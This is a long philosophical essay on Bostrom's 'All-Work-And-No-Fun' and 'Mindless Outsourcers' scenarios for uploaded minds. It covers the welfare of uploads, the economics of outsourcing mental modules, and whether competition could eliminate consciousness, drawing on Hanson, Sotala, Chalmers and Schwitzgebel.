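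Even comforts that take few resources may be lost. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's work, one commenter argued that uploads who cared about luxurious surroundings would lose to those who ignored them and put all their attention into the job. Someone replied that surroundings can be luxurious without being very distracting. This seems right, since a pleasant virtual office need not take up any working time.

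The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the Econlib review, has two stronger objections. He thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" people they could find: humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He also asks why employers would not threaten uploads with pain. Hanson infers from the rarity of physical punishment in modern workplaces that pain is seldom useful in advanced jobs. Caplan answers that such punishment is rare because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution strongly motivated them.

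How strong that example is depends on whether an upload could leave. Alexander reports that Hanson expects little slavery, because the rule of law would be strong and free workers would already cost no more than subsistence. Caplan's objections are also hard to reconcile, since an employer with plenty of docile volunteers would have little reason to torture anyone. The danger is greater for copies outside the law. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy might torture millions of its duplicates into working as slaves in hidden places. In the 2016 book, uploads fear the theft of their minds more than the end of any particular copy.

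In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging how happy uploads would be by asking how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. How people feel now is somewhat more relevant. In worldwide surveys, most people call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers ask how often people have recently had good and bad feelings, the net result is about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. But an upload's mood would be easy to change with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. In the unregulated economy that Bostrom considers, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood brought the highest return, so uploads' happiness would depend on which mood is most productive.

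Bostrom doesn't think anybody knows how happy the uploads would be. If joyful eagerness is the best state for most jobs, their world could be close to paradise. But cheerful workers may waste energy or be too prone to fanciful ideas, and an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might produce more. People's ordinary cheerfulness may be a signal of health, popularity and confidence. Giving that impression could have made our ancestors more welcome in their groups, leaving humans happier than their work required. In that case, auditing could threaten good moods as well as poetry. Bostrom also imagines a bleak case in which someone runs on a steep treadmill with no break until they die 49 years later.

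Hanson and Bostrom differ mainly over who decides what uploads' lives are like. Hanson's contract lawyer agrees only to copies whose lives she thinks worth living, which sets a minimum for the welfare she expects them to have. That minimum holds only if her forecast is right and nobody can later change a copy's mind against its will. In Bostrom's scenario, owners of capital set uploads' moods for profit, so there is no minimum unless happiness is profitable or some authority imposes one. He therefore thinks it would be valuable for someone to be able to intervene if things went badly, and for uploads to have a way to die if their lives became worse than not existing.

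### Whether a life of enjoyed work lacks anything

Alexander remains worried despite Hanson's reassurance. If engineers could adjust an upload's brain without understanding all of it, they could suppress its sexual desire, as Hanson considers possible, and give it a better version of today's stimulants to keep its mind from drifting. They could also control its reward centre, the brain system that produces pleasure. Alexander thinks questions about leisure would become irrelevant if uploads controlled their own reward centres. If employers controlled them, he would consider the condition more abject than slavery. Workers might never think, or want to think, about anything except their current task.

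Alexander concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world of people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day, but he still objects to it. He thinks human values include more than material security. The contented and shallow society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* also has low crime, ample food and full employment. Alexander accepts that his values are provincial and arbitrary, but he would still defend them.

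Hanson answers that Alexander undervalues work. Alexander has a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and also writes long, careful essays. Hanson thinks many copies of him, much as he is now, would be in demand in an economy of uploads. He also notes that many of the people we most admire are workaholics.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only leisure has value, but Bostrom's list includes philosophy, literature and scientific discovery, which some people do for a living. A society of uploads absorbed in research would keep a good deal of what he wants to preserve, and much more than a society of equally happy uploads making tiny improvements to an economic statistic. Hanson expects automation to leave most jobs at least modestly challenging, but competition favours interesting work only if customers will pay for it.

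The happy statisticians lack nothing if only feelings make a life go well, but they lack a great deal if friendship, love and understanding are good in themselves. In a footnote to the 2014 passage, Bostrom writes that an outcome could be deeply objectionable even if every worker were constantly pleased, though moral theories disagree about why. He adds that any plausible assessment would still treat how people feel as important.

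Hanson advises readers to consider this society from its typical residents' point of view before rejecting it. Foragers might have been appalled by farmers, and farmers by us, yet most of us don't think our lives are worthless. Caplan, in an earlier and friendlier post on Econlib, calls this "sweet grapes", an attempt to persuade readers that they will like the future once they have it. The residents' approval would be good evidence of how they felt but weaker evidence that their way of life was good, since investors would have chosen them partly for their willingness to accept it. Our own fondness for leisure also came from selection, so it cannot settle the matter either.

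Hanson defends the lives of uploads as worth living compared with never existing, while Bostrom calls the All-Work-And-No-Fun world impoverished compared with what conscious beings could have had instead. They could both be right about the same world. Hardware time used for play could have run another worker, so choosing between a larger population of contented workers and a smaller one with more leisure depends on how much an additional happy life is worth.

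## Outsourcing mental functions to specialised modules

In the Mindless Outsourcers scenario, competition leads uploads to buy more and more of their thinking from specialists, whereas an upload that merely never plays may still do all of its own thinking.

Bostrom places this outsourcing some time after uploads begin to copy themselves. Taking a mind apart requires much more knowledge than copying it whole, but gradual progress in neuroscience and AI eventually provides that knowledge. Engineers can then isolate a module, a separable part of a mind that performs one function, and connect it to modules from other uploaded minds. The modules may need training before they can exchange signals usefully.

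A common standard would save some of that training. A module that meets the standard can work with many others, which makes it more productive, so competition pushes suppliers to conform. Bostrom allows that there might be several standards, with some modules specialising in translating between them.

Uploads can buy mental functions as services. In Bostrom's examples, an upload buys time from Arithmetic-Modules Inc. whenever it has accounts to do, and hires a professional language module to put its thoughts into words. It also hires an executive module to scan its goals and manage its assets to fulfil them, so it stops making even personal decisions. Some uploads might prefer to keep their own faculties, and Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. He expects more efficient uploads to outcompete them over time.

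### Where the idea came from

Bostrom refers to three earlier writers who speculated about such minds, including the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky described a mind as a collection of many small processes, none of them intelligent on its own. If he was right, every mind already divides its work among such processes, and an engineer could in principle replace some of them. Moravec imagined robots that would learn from experience, surpass human intelligence and take over most human tasks.

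In his essay *Networking in the Mind Age*, which Bostrom dates to 1996, Alexander Chislenko built on Moravec's forecast but found it strange that AI visionaries still imagined separate machines. A robot that slips on a banana peel can learn from the fall, but Chislenko argued that it would do better to send its experience to a larger machine, which would combine it with other robots' experience and send all the robots an improved method. If someone told the robot a joke in ancient Greek, it would forward the sound to a linguistics expert on the network and get back the meaning and a witty reply. Robots or their owners would buy or rent such knowledge and store locally only what they used often or might need urgently.

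Chislenko concluded that the traditional notion of a single self would not apply to such a robot. If it made a stupid mistake, the cause might be a temporary condition spread across many servers, and already gone by the time its owner complained. He did not think this was a disaster. People had been moving functions outside their bodies for thousands of years, and he described medicine as a shared, external immune system. He also expected old and new forms of intelligence mostly to coexist, as single-celled organisms have survived alongside animals. But single-celled organisms survive because they do better than animals in many environments, and Bostrom worries that there may be no environment where minds like ours do better than their competitors.

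Mark Humphrys proposed a more practical scheme, the World-Wide-Mind. AI researchers would keep the minds of their software agents on their own servers, and other people would use them remotely instead of installing them. Even this scheme needed a common standard, because the servers had to be independent of any particular programming language or type of computer.

### When it pays to buy a function

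Bostrom notes that a large economics literature on contracts and the size of firms bears on the scenario, but he leaves it aside. In the classic work, *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate production. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices, negotiate contracts and say in advance what they will want. A firm avoids some of these costs because an employer can tell employees what to do. But as a firm grows, organising each extra task tends to cost more, and managers make more mistakes. Coase concluded that a firm will expand until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

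An upload faces a similar choice about each of its mental functions. Let h be the upload's cost of performing a function itself, p the market price, and k the cost of coordinating with an outside module, which includes finding it, explaining the task and checking the result. Outsourcing is cheaper when p + k < h.

Suppose that the in-house cost h is 3 and the specialist's price p is 1. If the coordination cost k is 2.5, outsourcing costs 3.5 in total, so the upload does better to keep the function in-house. If a common standard cuts k to 0.5, the total falls to 1.5, half the in-house cost. The specialist is three times as efficient as the upload in both cases, but outsourcing is cheaper only when k is below 2. Outsourcing might therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly once interfaces improved.

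Training raises the cost of the first purchase. If connecting a new module costs 600 once, and each use then saves 1.5, the upload must use it more than 400 times to profit. Copies could share this cost. Kaj Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a message to a transhumanist mailing list, noted that copies of one upload are already "standardized", so a method of linking two of them would soon work for the whole family. The same should hold for links to outside modules. A family of 1,000 copies could train one connection, duplicate it and recover the cost even if each member used the module only once. Large families would therefore outsource functions that a lone upload would do better to keep, adding to the advantage they already have from copying.

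A hobbyist in this example pays 3 for something that costs its rivals 1.5. An upload with savings might afford the difference indefinitely, but it could ruin one whose wage barely covers its hardware.

The economist Frank Knight argued that firms arise because people with good judgement take charge of others. Coase replied that such people could sell their advice instead, as many advisers already did, and that one can imagine a system in which everyone buys all advice or knowledge as needed. Coase was objecting to Knight rather than making a forecast, but the system he imagined is close to what Bostrom describes.

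However, Coase's theory leaves open whether better technology would break minds into smaller pieces. He pointed out that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work internally. The telephone makes it easier to deal with suppliers and to manage a distant branch, so it could make firms smaller or larger. Similarly, fast connections between modules might help an upload buy functions from outside or run a much larger mind of its own. Bostrom allows for both results, mentioning niches for individual modules and for vast colonies of them, though neither would be a human-like mind.

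Uploads could also reverse this outsourcing. Coase cites an account of Russian industry in which factories lost their purpose when bonded labour ended, because workers no longer had to gather under an overseer. The factories regained it after 1846, when power machinery brought workers together again. Similarly, an upload that had stopped doing its own arithmetic could buy and install a copy of an arithmetic module if outside services became expensive. This would restore the function, but not necessarily the upload's own way of performing it.

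### Whether the modules would fit together

Bostrom raises the main objection himself. A mathematics module might have to be tailored to the language module, and both to the executive module, for the three to work well together. Standards might then be almost unworkable, and the most efficient unit might be a bundle of abilities about as large as a human mind.

The economist Oliver Williamson argues in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), that simple market contracts usually work well for generic assets, which a supplier could use to serve many customers. They work less well when buyer and supplier have each invested in assets that suit the other, because neither can easily switch. Contracts cannot cover every contingency, so one side may take advantage of the other when something unexpected happens and the stakes are high. The more the two depend on each other, the stronger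 the case for putting them under one management. A language module that has spent years adapting to one upload's thoughts would be a highly specific asset.

An invented example shows how far tailoring might protect human-like minds. Suppose a mind needs mathematics, language and executive functions, each of which costs 3 to run in-house and 1 to buy on the market. Each pair of functions must also be linked. A link is free if both functions are in-house, because they developed together, and costs 1.5 otherwise.

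| Functions bought | Cost of functions | Cost of links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| One | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Two | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

An upload that tried buying one function at a time would lose money on its first purchase and probably stop. But a newcomer built entirely from market modules would do the same work for 7.5 and could undercut it. Tailoring can therefore prevent gradual outsourcing without keeping human-like minds competitive. In this example, it fully protects them only if each link costs more than 2. If standards cut the cost of a link to 0.5, each successive purchase saves money, and the gradual process Bostrom describes can continue until every function is outsourced.

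Bostrom replies that human-type minds may be the best design only within the limits of biological neurons. Evolution could not copy a module from one brain into another, send large amounts of information directly between brains, or build structures that neurons cannot easily form. Once engineers can do these things, the most efficient design may be very different.

This means nobody should be confident that human-sized bundles will survive. They still might, because some of the need for tailoring may come from the tasks themselves. For example, to put somebody's thoughts into words, a language module needs access to much of what that person knows and means, whatever hardware it runs on. Faster connections make this information easier to send, but not necessarily easier to interpret.

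Williamson also warns that economists can use transaction costs to explain almost anything after the fact. The parts of a single mind must coordinate too, so showing that coordination with an outside module has high costs is not enough. The difference between the two costs is what matters, and nobody has measured it for minds.

### What evidence would help

Sotala and Valpola (2012) argue in *Coalescing Minds* that most areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, run variations of one basic algorithm. When surgeons routed signals from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally processes sound, that area developed visual representations. Adults who received images through a display on the tongue also began to experience them as sight. If different areas use similar methods, engineers might need only a few kinds of interface to connect them.

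But the same paper gives reasons why a standard interface might not be enough. Adult brain areas have specialised, so a person who loses the area responsible for colour vision may never see colour again. Each area must also learn from experience what its neighbours' signals mean. Sotala and Valpola therefore expect a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension. Modules that share an algorithm could perhaps learn to work together, but each pair may have to do so separately because the connections are learned.

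The physical interface is a serious obstacle for biological people. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and Sotala and Valpola think that joining two minds would probably require at least millions of connections. They cite a 96-electrode implant that let a paralysed person control a robotic hand. Uploads would avoid this obstacle because engineers could connect them in software. The engineers would still need to find out which connections were useful, but they could test many arrangements on copies. Sotala and Valpola cite Carl Shulman's observation that uploads willing to undergo such experiments and let researchers delete the failures might gain a considerable advantage.

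AI systems could provide a more direct test, because developers can give a task to a single model or divide it among several agents that exchange messages. A fair comparison would give both the same amount of computing power, since a team might otherwise do better just by using more. It would also include tasks that need different amounts of communication. Agents searching separate documents need to exchange little information, while agents working through a long chain of reasoning together must update one another at every step.

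Bostrom's scenario would gain stronger support if narrow modules, built by different developers and joined through a common interface, outperformed a general model at the same total cost. Teams of complete general-purpose models would not confirm it even if they clearly outperformed single models, because such teams resemble companies, which can be made up of complete, human-sized minds.

### Joining minds instead of buying parts

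In later work, Sotala described another way separate minds might disappear. In a 2009 message, he compared a society to an airliner's cockpit. When air traffic control gives the captain a new altitude, the other crew members hear it too and begin to adjust before the captain has finished replying. If the captain mishears, the co-pilot can supply the missing information. The crew works as a single information-processing system, and uploads could do the same much faster if they shared knowledge directly. Sotala thought that closely connected uploads would lose some of their individuality and outcompete those who stayed apart. He accepted that engineers might have to tailor the connection to each mind.

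Sotala and Valpola develop this into the idea of a coalesced mind, which forms when two or more minds become so closely connected that each can consciously access what the others know. They propose connecting minds through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain. If every exocortex had a standard interface, people would learn it once, as they learn a language, and could then communicate with strangers immediately.

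Sotala and Valpola expect selection to favour minds that don't care about losing their identity. Employers might copy the best worker in a profession millions of times for an edge of a tenth of a percent. Similarly, a small advantage from merging could let minds with weak attachments to their identity dominate. They compare these minds to bacteria, which readily accept useful genes from one another and would gain nothing by preserving their genetic identity.

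Sotala's 2012 essay *Technology will destroy human nature* places both processes in a broader argument that human nature has lasted partly because people could not change it. They could not merge their minds, rewrite their desires or hand their thinking over to programs, and technology may remove each of these limits. His example is a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman repeatedly moved viral RNA to fresh dishes that supplied everything it needed to replicate. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 nucleotide bases to 220, because shorter strands replicated faster.

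The experiment is an example of selection removing functions that the environment supplies. The short strands flourished only because somebody kept providing fresh dishes, and uploads that outsourced functions would similarly depend on their suppliers. If those services often failed, uploads that kept their own abilities in reserve might do better than competitors that were cheaper to run. Chislenko allowed for this when he expected robots to store urgently needed knowledge locally. How much of a mind would survive as a reserve depends on how reliable the market is. A seller could also reduce the risk by installing a backup module.

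### What remains when someone else manages the goals

An upload that buys an arithmetic module can still decide what to calculate, but an executive module makes the upload's decisions, including what else to buy. In Coase's account, someone who hires labour states the general limits of the work and settles the details later. An upload that buys an executive module leaves those details to the module.

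One could answer that the module would still serve the person's goals, since in Bostrom's example it scans the upload's goals and acts on them. This works if the goals are complete and stable enough to scan. But people often discover what they want by making choices and living with the results, and an upload that no longer makes choices would have fewer occasions to change its mind. The module might also introduce other preferences, particularly if engineers had taken it from another uploaded mind. Sotala and Valpola list as an open question whether people could transfer memories and knowledge without also transferring values.

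The upload would also struggle to notice if the module served it badly, since it would have given up much of the judgement needed to check. It could hire a second module to audit the first, but then it would have to trust the auditor. Bostrom suggests a better safeguard in a footnote about changes to one's own mind. Before making a change, an upload could give trusted agents the power to reverse it if they believed that the earlier self would not have approved. It could appoint a copy of itself to do this. That would keep a complete version of the person running, at least for a time, on hardware that a less cautious competitor could use for paid work.

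*Mind Uploading*, a 2014 essay by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes how people might gradually replace parts of their brains until nothing biological remained. An artificial part takes over each function, and the whole mind may continue. An outsourcing upload instead shares its arithmetic, language and planning modules with thousands of other customers. Only its memories, its goals and the legal ownership of its assets might still belong to it alone. It would resemble a charitable foundation whose founder has died, with professional managers carrying out written instructions. It is a separate question whether anyone would still be there to experience the results.

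*The Future of Human Evolution, The Modern Chicken Evolution* (2019), a blog post, compares Bostrom's outsourcers to farmed chickens. Breeders have produced featherless chickens that need less air-conditioning in hot climates, and there is a blind strain that tolerates crowding better. The farm makes up for what the birds have lost, but the farmer chose the changes and profits from them. An upload that buys a single service is much better off because it can refuse. It becomes more like the chickens if an executive module decides which of the upload's remaining functions to keep and the module's seller profits from each function the upload gives up.

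Even an upload's goals might not last. Sotala and Valpola imagine a society in which merged minds have shared nearly all their knowledge and memories, so only their core preferences distinguish them. They suggest that it might then make more sense to talk about the wealth and position of each preference than about the minds that carry it. Preferences would also compete, and a mind that wants only to replicate should, all else being equal, spread faster than one that must protect a particular landmark, because it has more options. Some narrower goals could survive through alliances. In their example, a mind devoted to Finland's economic interests might merge with one devoted to Sweden's because serving both would be fairly easy.

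## Whether competition would remove consciousness

Once an upload has outsourced most of its thinking, there may be nobody left to experience the results. Bostrom considers this possibility by asking which complex things people value today. Companies and states are more complex than any person, but most people value them only as far as they serve human needs, and close them down without regret when they don't. Parts of minds don't matter in themselves either. Nobody thinks it wrong to delete a piece of code, and a neurosurgeon harms no one by removing the source of a patient's epilepsy if the rest of the brain then works better. Bostrom thinks most of us would value alien systems about as complex as a brain only if we believed they could have experiences.

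The most efficient systems of the future might be more like companies or single modules than like people. An economy could then be full of systems smarter than anything alive today yet contain no being whose welfare matters. Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society", and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he compares it to a Disneyland with no children. His concern is the absence of experience, so a society of conscious uploads would still count as inhabited.

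Bostrom says we can imagine such a society, but he does not argue that efficient complexes of modules would lack experience. His 2014 book is similarly cautious. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, artificial minds may not be conscious in the long run if consciousness isn't the most effective way for them to earn wages. Bostrom leaves open some of the steps needed to estimate how likely this outcome is.

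### What would have to be true

Competition could remove consciousness only if three conditions held. First, consciousness would have to depend on how a mind is built, and not just on what it can do. If every system able to run a company were conscious, competition might produce strange minds, but they would still be conscious. Second, the most efficient design would have to lack something consciousness requires. Third, there would have to be nothing else that kept conscious minds in existence, such as laws, customers who insist on a conscious nurse, or owners who want conscious heirs.

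Someone can be unsure about each condition and still think the conclusion unlikely. If they gave each of the three conditions an even chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, they would put the probability of an uninhabited society at one in eight.

Bostrom mentions that consciousness, like poetry, might survive as a signal of other good qualities. It seems less suited to this than poetry, however, because a customer can hear a poem but cannot observe another mind's experience, and an unconscious module might imitate every outward sign of experience.

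The moral conclusion also depends on the assumption that a being must be conscious for its welfare to matter. Shulman and Bostrom note in a footnote to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some accounts of moral status do not require this. On those accounts, agents that pursue goals could matter even if they felt nothing, so a society of outsourcers without consciousness might have some value. Most people would probably still regard that outcome as a terrible loss.

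### Whether consciousness does anything

Consciousness may be useful. A mind that is aware of its own thoughts may be better at catching mistakes or noticing that someone is manipulating it. If so, competition would preserve consciousness, but only until something cheaper did the same work. For example, suppose an upload spends 10 percent of its income on conscious self-monitoring that prevents errors worth 15 percent. It would do better than an upload that didn't monitor itself, but worse than one that used an unconscious module to catch the same errors for 3 percent.

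Consciousness might instead be a by-product of certain computations, as heat is a by-product of a running engine. In that case, engineers could not remove it from a mind without changing the computations. It would last unless a different method could produce the same results more efficiently without those computations.

A third possibility, which philosophers call epiphenomenalism, is that consciousness has no effects. It would then make no difference to what an upload earns, so competition would neither favour nor penalise it. It would survive only if the processes that give rise to it survived for other reasons. People could not find out by asking, because an upload's experiences would not cause its statements about them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) give a reason to doubt this view in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They think a plausible theory should help explain why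 people have a concept of consciousness and talk about it, which consciousness could not do if it had no effects.

In all three cases, selection acts on the resources a system uses and the results it produces, not on whether it is conscious. The uninhabited society could therefore arise only if consciousness, or the computation behind it, used more resources than some substitute. Evolution produced conscious brains even though brains use a lot of energy, which suggests that consciousness at least came with something useful. But evolution had to build with neurons, and Bostrom worries that consciousness may belong to "a transient phase in the history of intelligent life".

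### What gradual replacement shows

The best-known argument that a mind could change its material and stay conscious concerns a brain whose neurons are replaced one by one. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses it to defend the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same experiences whatever they are made of. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on outside inputs.

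Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain would feel nothing, despite having the same organisation. Engineers could turn the brain into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does exactly what the neuron did. At some point the person's experience would have to disappear. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would end all of it, and no known law of nature has a break like that. If it faded, someone would be halfway through the process, and Chalmers calls this person Joe. At a basketball game, Joe sees tepid pink but insists that the players' uniforms are bright red. He reasons as well as ever, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds both outcomes very implausible and concludes that the person's experience would not change.

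The philosopher John Searle had imagined a different Joe, who realises with horror that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that every part of Joe's brain responds exactly as it did before, so nothing in it could correspond to this horror.

Chalmers adds a second case, in which engineers install a silicon circuit beside a group of neurons and connect both to a switch. If the circuit produced a different experience, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. The person would notice nothing, even while paying full attention. Chalmers claims only that denying his principle has implausible consequences, not that either case proves it.

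If the argument works, a faithful upload is conscious, as Bostrom's story assumes at the start. But the argument does not cover a mind that engineers have redesigned. Chalmers writes that if a silicon system does not duplicate the original organisation, the principle "does not even come into play". An upload buys an arithmetic module because the module works differently from its own arithmetic, so each purchase changes the upload's organisation. Joe's case was so strange because his experience faded while everything else stayed the same. Experience often fades as the brain's functioning changes, as when people fall asleep, and nobody finds that paradoxical.

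Outsourcing would also make the loss of consciousness harder to notice. Once an upload has hired a language module to put its thoughts into words, its descriptions of its own experiences come partly from the module. A module trained to write convincing descriptions might keep producing them after the upload had stopped experiencing anything.

*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) challenges the argument even for faithful copies by describing how consciousness could disappear without fading or suddenly stopping. Suppose a conscious experience simply is a large-scale pattern of brain activity, as water is H2O and not just any liquid that looks and behaves like water. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether it still counts as brain activity. Halfway through, there would be no definite answer to whether Joe has the original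 vivid experience, but he would definitely not be having a dimmer one. This reply assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that it involves a single pattern across much of the brain. Mogensen calls both assumptions plausible but controversial.

Mogensen tries to show that one can resist Chalmers's argument, but doing so would not show that silicon minds feel nothing. If they do feel nothing, consciousness is lost when people upload, before anyone outsources any functions. Competition would still matter because it would determine how quickly uploads outnumbered biological people.

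### What theories of consciousness imply for modules

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, also raises doubts about whether uploads would be conscious. It identifies consciousness with the degree to which a physical system integrates information, roughly how much its parts affect one another as a whole beyond what they do separately. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch have argued that a conventional digital computer would have next to no consciousness even if it simulated a brain perfectly, because consciousness in this theory depends on the physical circuits and not on the program. An upload on ordinary chips would then have almost no consciousness from the start, while the same upload on hardware wired more like a brain might be conscious. If competition favored the cheaper hardware, chip prices could determine whether uploads were conscious.

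The theory also allows very simple devices to be slightly conscious. Tononi accepts that a photodiode, which detects light, could have one bit of consciousness. A society of machines might therefore never be entirely without consciousness, but many one-bit experiences would do little to reassure people who worry about a "Disneyland without children".

Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory because it lets a system have any amount of consciousness, whatever its psychological abilities. They expect the truth to be closer to three other kinds of theory. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Attention schema theory explains consciousness in terms of the brain's simplified model of its own attention. In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself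 as being in that state. A machine could in principle meet any of these descriptions. According to Mogensen, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a leading advocate of the workspace theory, sees no reason why simulating the relevant brain architecture would not produce an artificial consciousness.

On these theories, how modules communicate matters more than who owns them. An upload that uses an outside service to add two numbers is like a person using a calculator, and is no less conscious as a result. An upload might also outsource planning, language and memory. The whole system might then have a global workspace if one module makes the current problem available to all the others, and they all respond to each other's results. But if each supplier receives only the few facts it needs for its own task, there may be no workspace.

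The difficulty of connecting modules therefore matters for consciousness as well as efficiency. The economic case for outsourcing is strongest when modules can work together through simple, standard messages, which is also when they are least likely to form a conscious whole. If modules must be closely tailored to each other, outsourcing is less attractive, but a complex that did succeed would probably be more tightly integrated.

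However, some of the modules might be conscious on their own, since they come from uploaded minds. An executive module that monitors goals, directs attention and chooses among plans may have much of what the workspace and higher-order theories require for consciousness. A society of outsourcers could then include many conscious executive modules, and it would be important to ask how good their lives were.

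Bostrom and Shulman believe that some AI systems with designs very different from a brain could be conscious. This makes a future without conscious beings less likely than if only human-like minds could be conscious. They still warn that unregulated evolution may not produce good results by default.

### Whether a company or a country could be conscious

Bostrom's comparison with companies and states makes it easier to believe that a complex system could be intelligent and feel nothing. He notes in passing that people generally assume such organisations have no consciousness beyond that of their members. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel challenges this assumption in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014). Materialists think that people are conscious because their matter is organised in the right way. Schwitzgebel argues that most materialists should then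 accept that a country can be conscious too.

Schwitzgebel begins with an imaginary alien whose brain is spread across a thousand tentacles. Its nerves carry light signals so quickly that it can detach the tentacles and send them across the sea without interrupting its thoughts. It writes philosophy about its own experiences, and he thinks it would be prejudice to deny that it is conscious just because its parts do not touch. Another alien looks like a woolly mammoth, but its head and hump contain ten million insects. Their interactions produce everything it says and does, including its appreciation of Shakespeare, which no single insect shares. If this alien is conscious, a group can be conscious. Most materialists also believe that rabbits are conscious, so a conscious group would not need to be very intelligent.

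The United States seems to qualify as conscious. It imports bananas, regulates its own pollution, responds to events outside its borders and issues statements about its own condition. It isn't a biological organism, but Schwitzgebel sees no reason why consciousness should require reproduction or a life cycle. He admits the conclusion is bizarre but says modern physics is too.

One possible response is to adopt a rule that no conscious being can have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel answers with an example from the philosopher Ned Block. If tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons, the rule implies that you would lose consciousness even if you behaved exactly as before. Tononi's theory has a similar rule, which allows consciousness only at whichever level of organisation integrates the most information. Schwitzgebel objects that a large and complicated enough election could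 integrate more information than any voter's brain. One additional postal ballot could then make every voter unconscious without changing how any of them behaved.

Kammerer looks for a way to keep materialism without accepting that the United States is conscious in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel restates his claim that the country meets every plausible materialist criterion for consciousness, such as self-monitoring and complex information processing, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016). In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018), List tentatively uses integrated information theory to argue that companies, courts and states can be agents without being conscious. Kramer objects in *What it might be like to be a group agent* that a group could in principle integrate information closely enough to be conscious,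 although its experiences would probably be very unlike those of its members.

When Schwitzgebel (2012) announced a draft of the paper in *New Paper in Draft*, he left open whether readers should accept that the United States is conscious, reject materialism, find a good reason to keep materialism without accepting that conclusion, or become more sceptical of this kind of metaphysics.

Even if companies feel nothing, a complex of modules might feel something. The members of a company exchange information slowly, mostly through speech and writing, whereas modules could exchange far more, much faster. A company's members are also conscious. If a conscious system can't have conscious parts, then a company can't be conscious, but a complex might be if its modules felt nothing separately. People already work with capable systems, such as companies, that they believe to be unconscious. But companies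 depend on human minds for their intelligence, so they are poor evidence that intelligence can exist without conscious minds.

If Schwitzgebel is right, the society Bostrom describes could be conscious as a whole even though none of its members are. This would be little consolation, since nobody would know whether the society was happy, and competition among its modules would not select for its happiness.

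### What researchers can test

No experiment can currently settle whether an artificial system is conscious, but researchers can investigate some of the steps in the argument. For example, they can list the features that a theory such as global workspace theory requires and look for them in a program. In a 2023 report that Mogensen quotes, Butlin and colleagues concluded that if the right causal relations are enough for consciousness, "conscious AI systems could realistically be built in the near term". Researchers can inspect a system to find out whether it has those causal relations, but not whether they are enough for consciousness. Chalmers and the defenders of a biological theory disagree on that point.

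Asking the system doesn't help much either. If someone carried out Chalmers's experiment with the switch, the person would report that the apple had stayed red throughout. Chalmers thinks this would be hard to dispute seriously, though he accepts it would not be proof. A critic can answer that the person would have said the same thing whatever happened to the experience, because the switch leaves behaviour unchanged. Reports from commercial modules would be even weaker evidence. If customers preferred conscious suppliers, every supplier would have a reason to train its modules to sound conscious or to imitate whatever features an inspector looked for.

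It should be easier to test whether competition favours designs that theorists associate with consciousness. Developers could build one system whose parts share a common workspace and another whose parts exchange only narrow messages, give both the same computing power and compare their work on many tasks. If the system with the workspace did better even on difficult, unfamiliar problems, there would be less reason to expect competition to eliminate workspaces. This result would not show whether a system with a workspace feels anything.

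### One large loss or many small ones

It also matters whether people would lose what they value in one step or in many. Suppose that consciousness depends on a single feature that everyone agrees is essential and inspectors can detect. An upload could lose it only by choosing to make copies without it, and most would presumably refuse. Uploads that didn't care could still make such copies, which would spread at a rate that depended on how much leaving out the feature saved.

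If the saving let unconscious copies grow 1 percent a year faster than conscious ones, they would take about 460 years to go from 1 percent of the population to half. If their ratio to conscious copies doubled every year, they would take less than seven years. A small change to an existing upload would probably save little, so others might have time to respond. The situation would be much worse if uploading itself removed consciousness, because uploads can reproduce so much faster than biological humans. And if nobody could detect consciousness, it could disappear without anyone knowing.

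The loss is harder to prevent if what people value consists of many small features, because each sacrifice then seems reasonable. Suppose an upload can repeatedly give up 1 percent of what it still values about its life in return for running 2 percent more copies. If value adds up across copies, every trade increases the total by about 1 percent. After a hundred trades, each copy has only 37 percent of what the original had, but there are more than seven times as many copies, and the total is about 2.7 times as large. After five hundred trades, each copy has less than 1 percent of what the original had, but the total is even larger.

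This calculation treats the features as independent, but the value of the others probably depends on consciousness. Friendship, humour and curiosity may be worth much less, or nothing, to someone who cannot feel. One of the trades could then destroy the value of everything that remained, and the upload might not know in advance which one.

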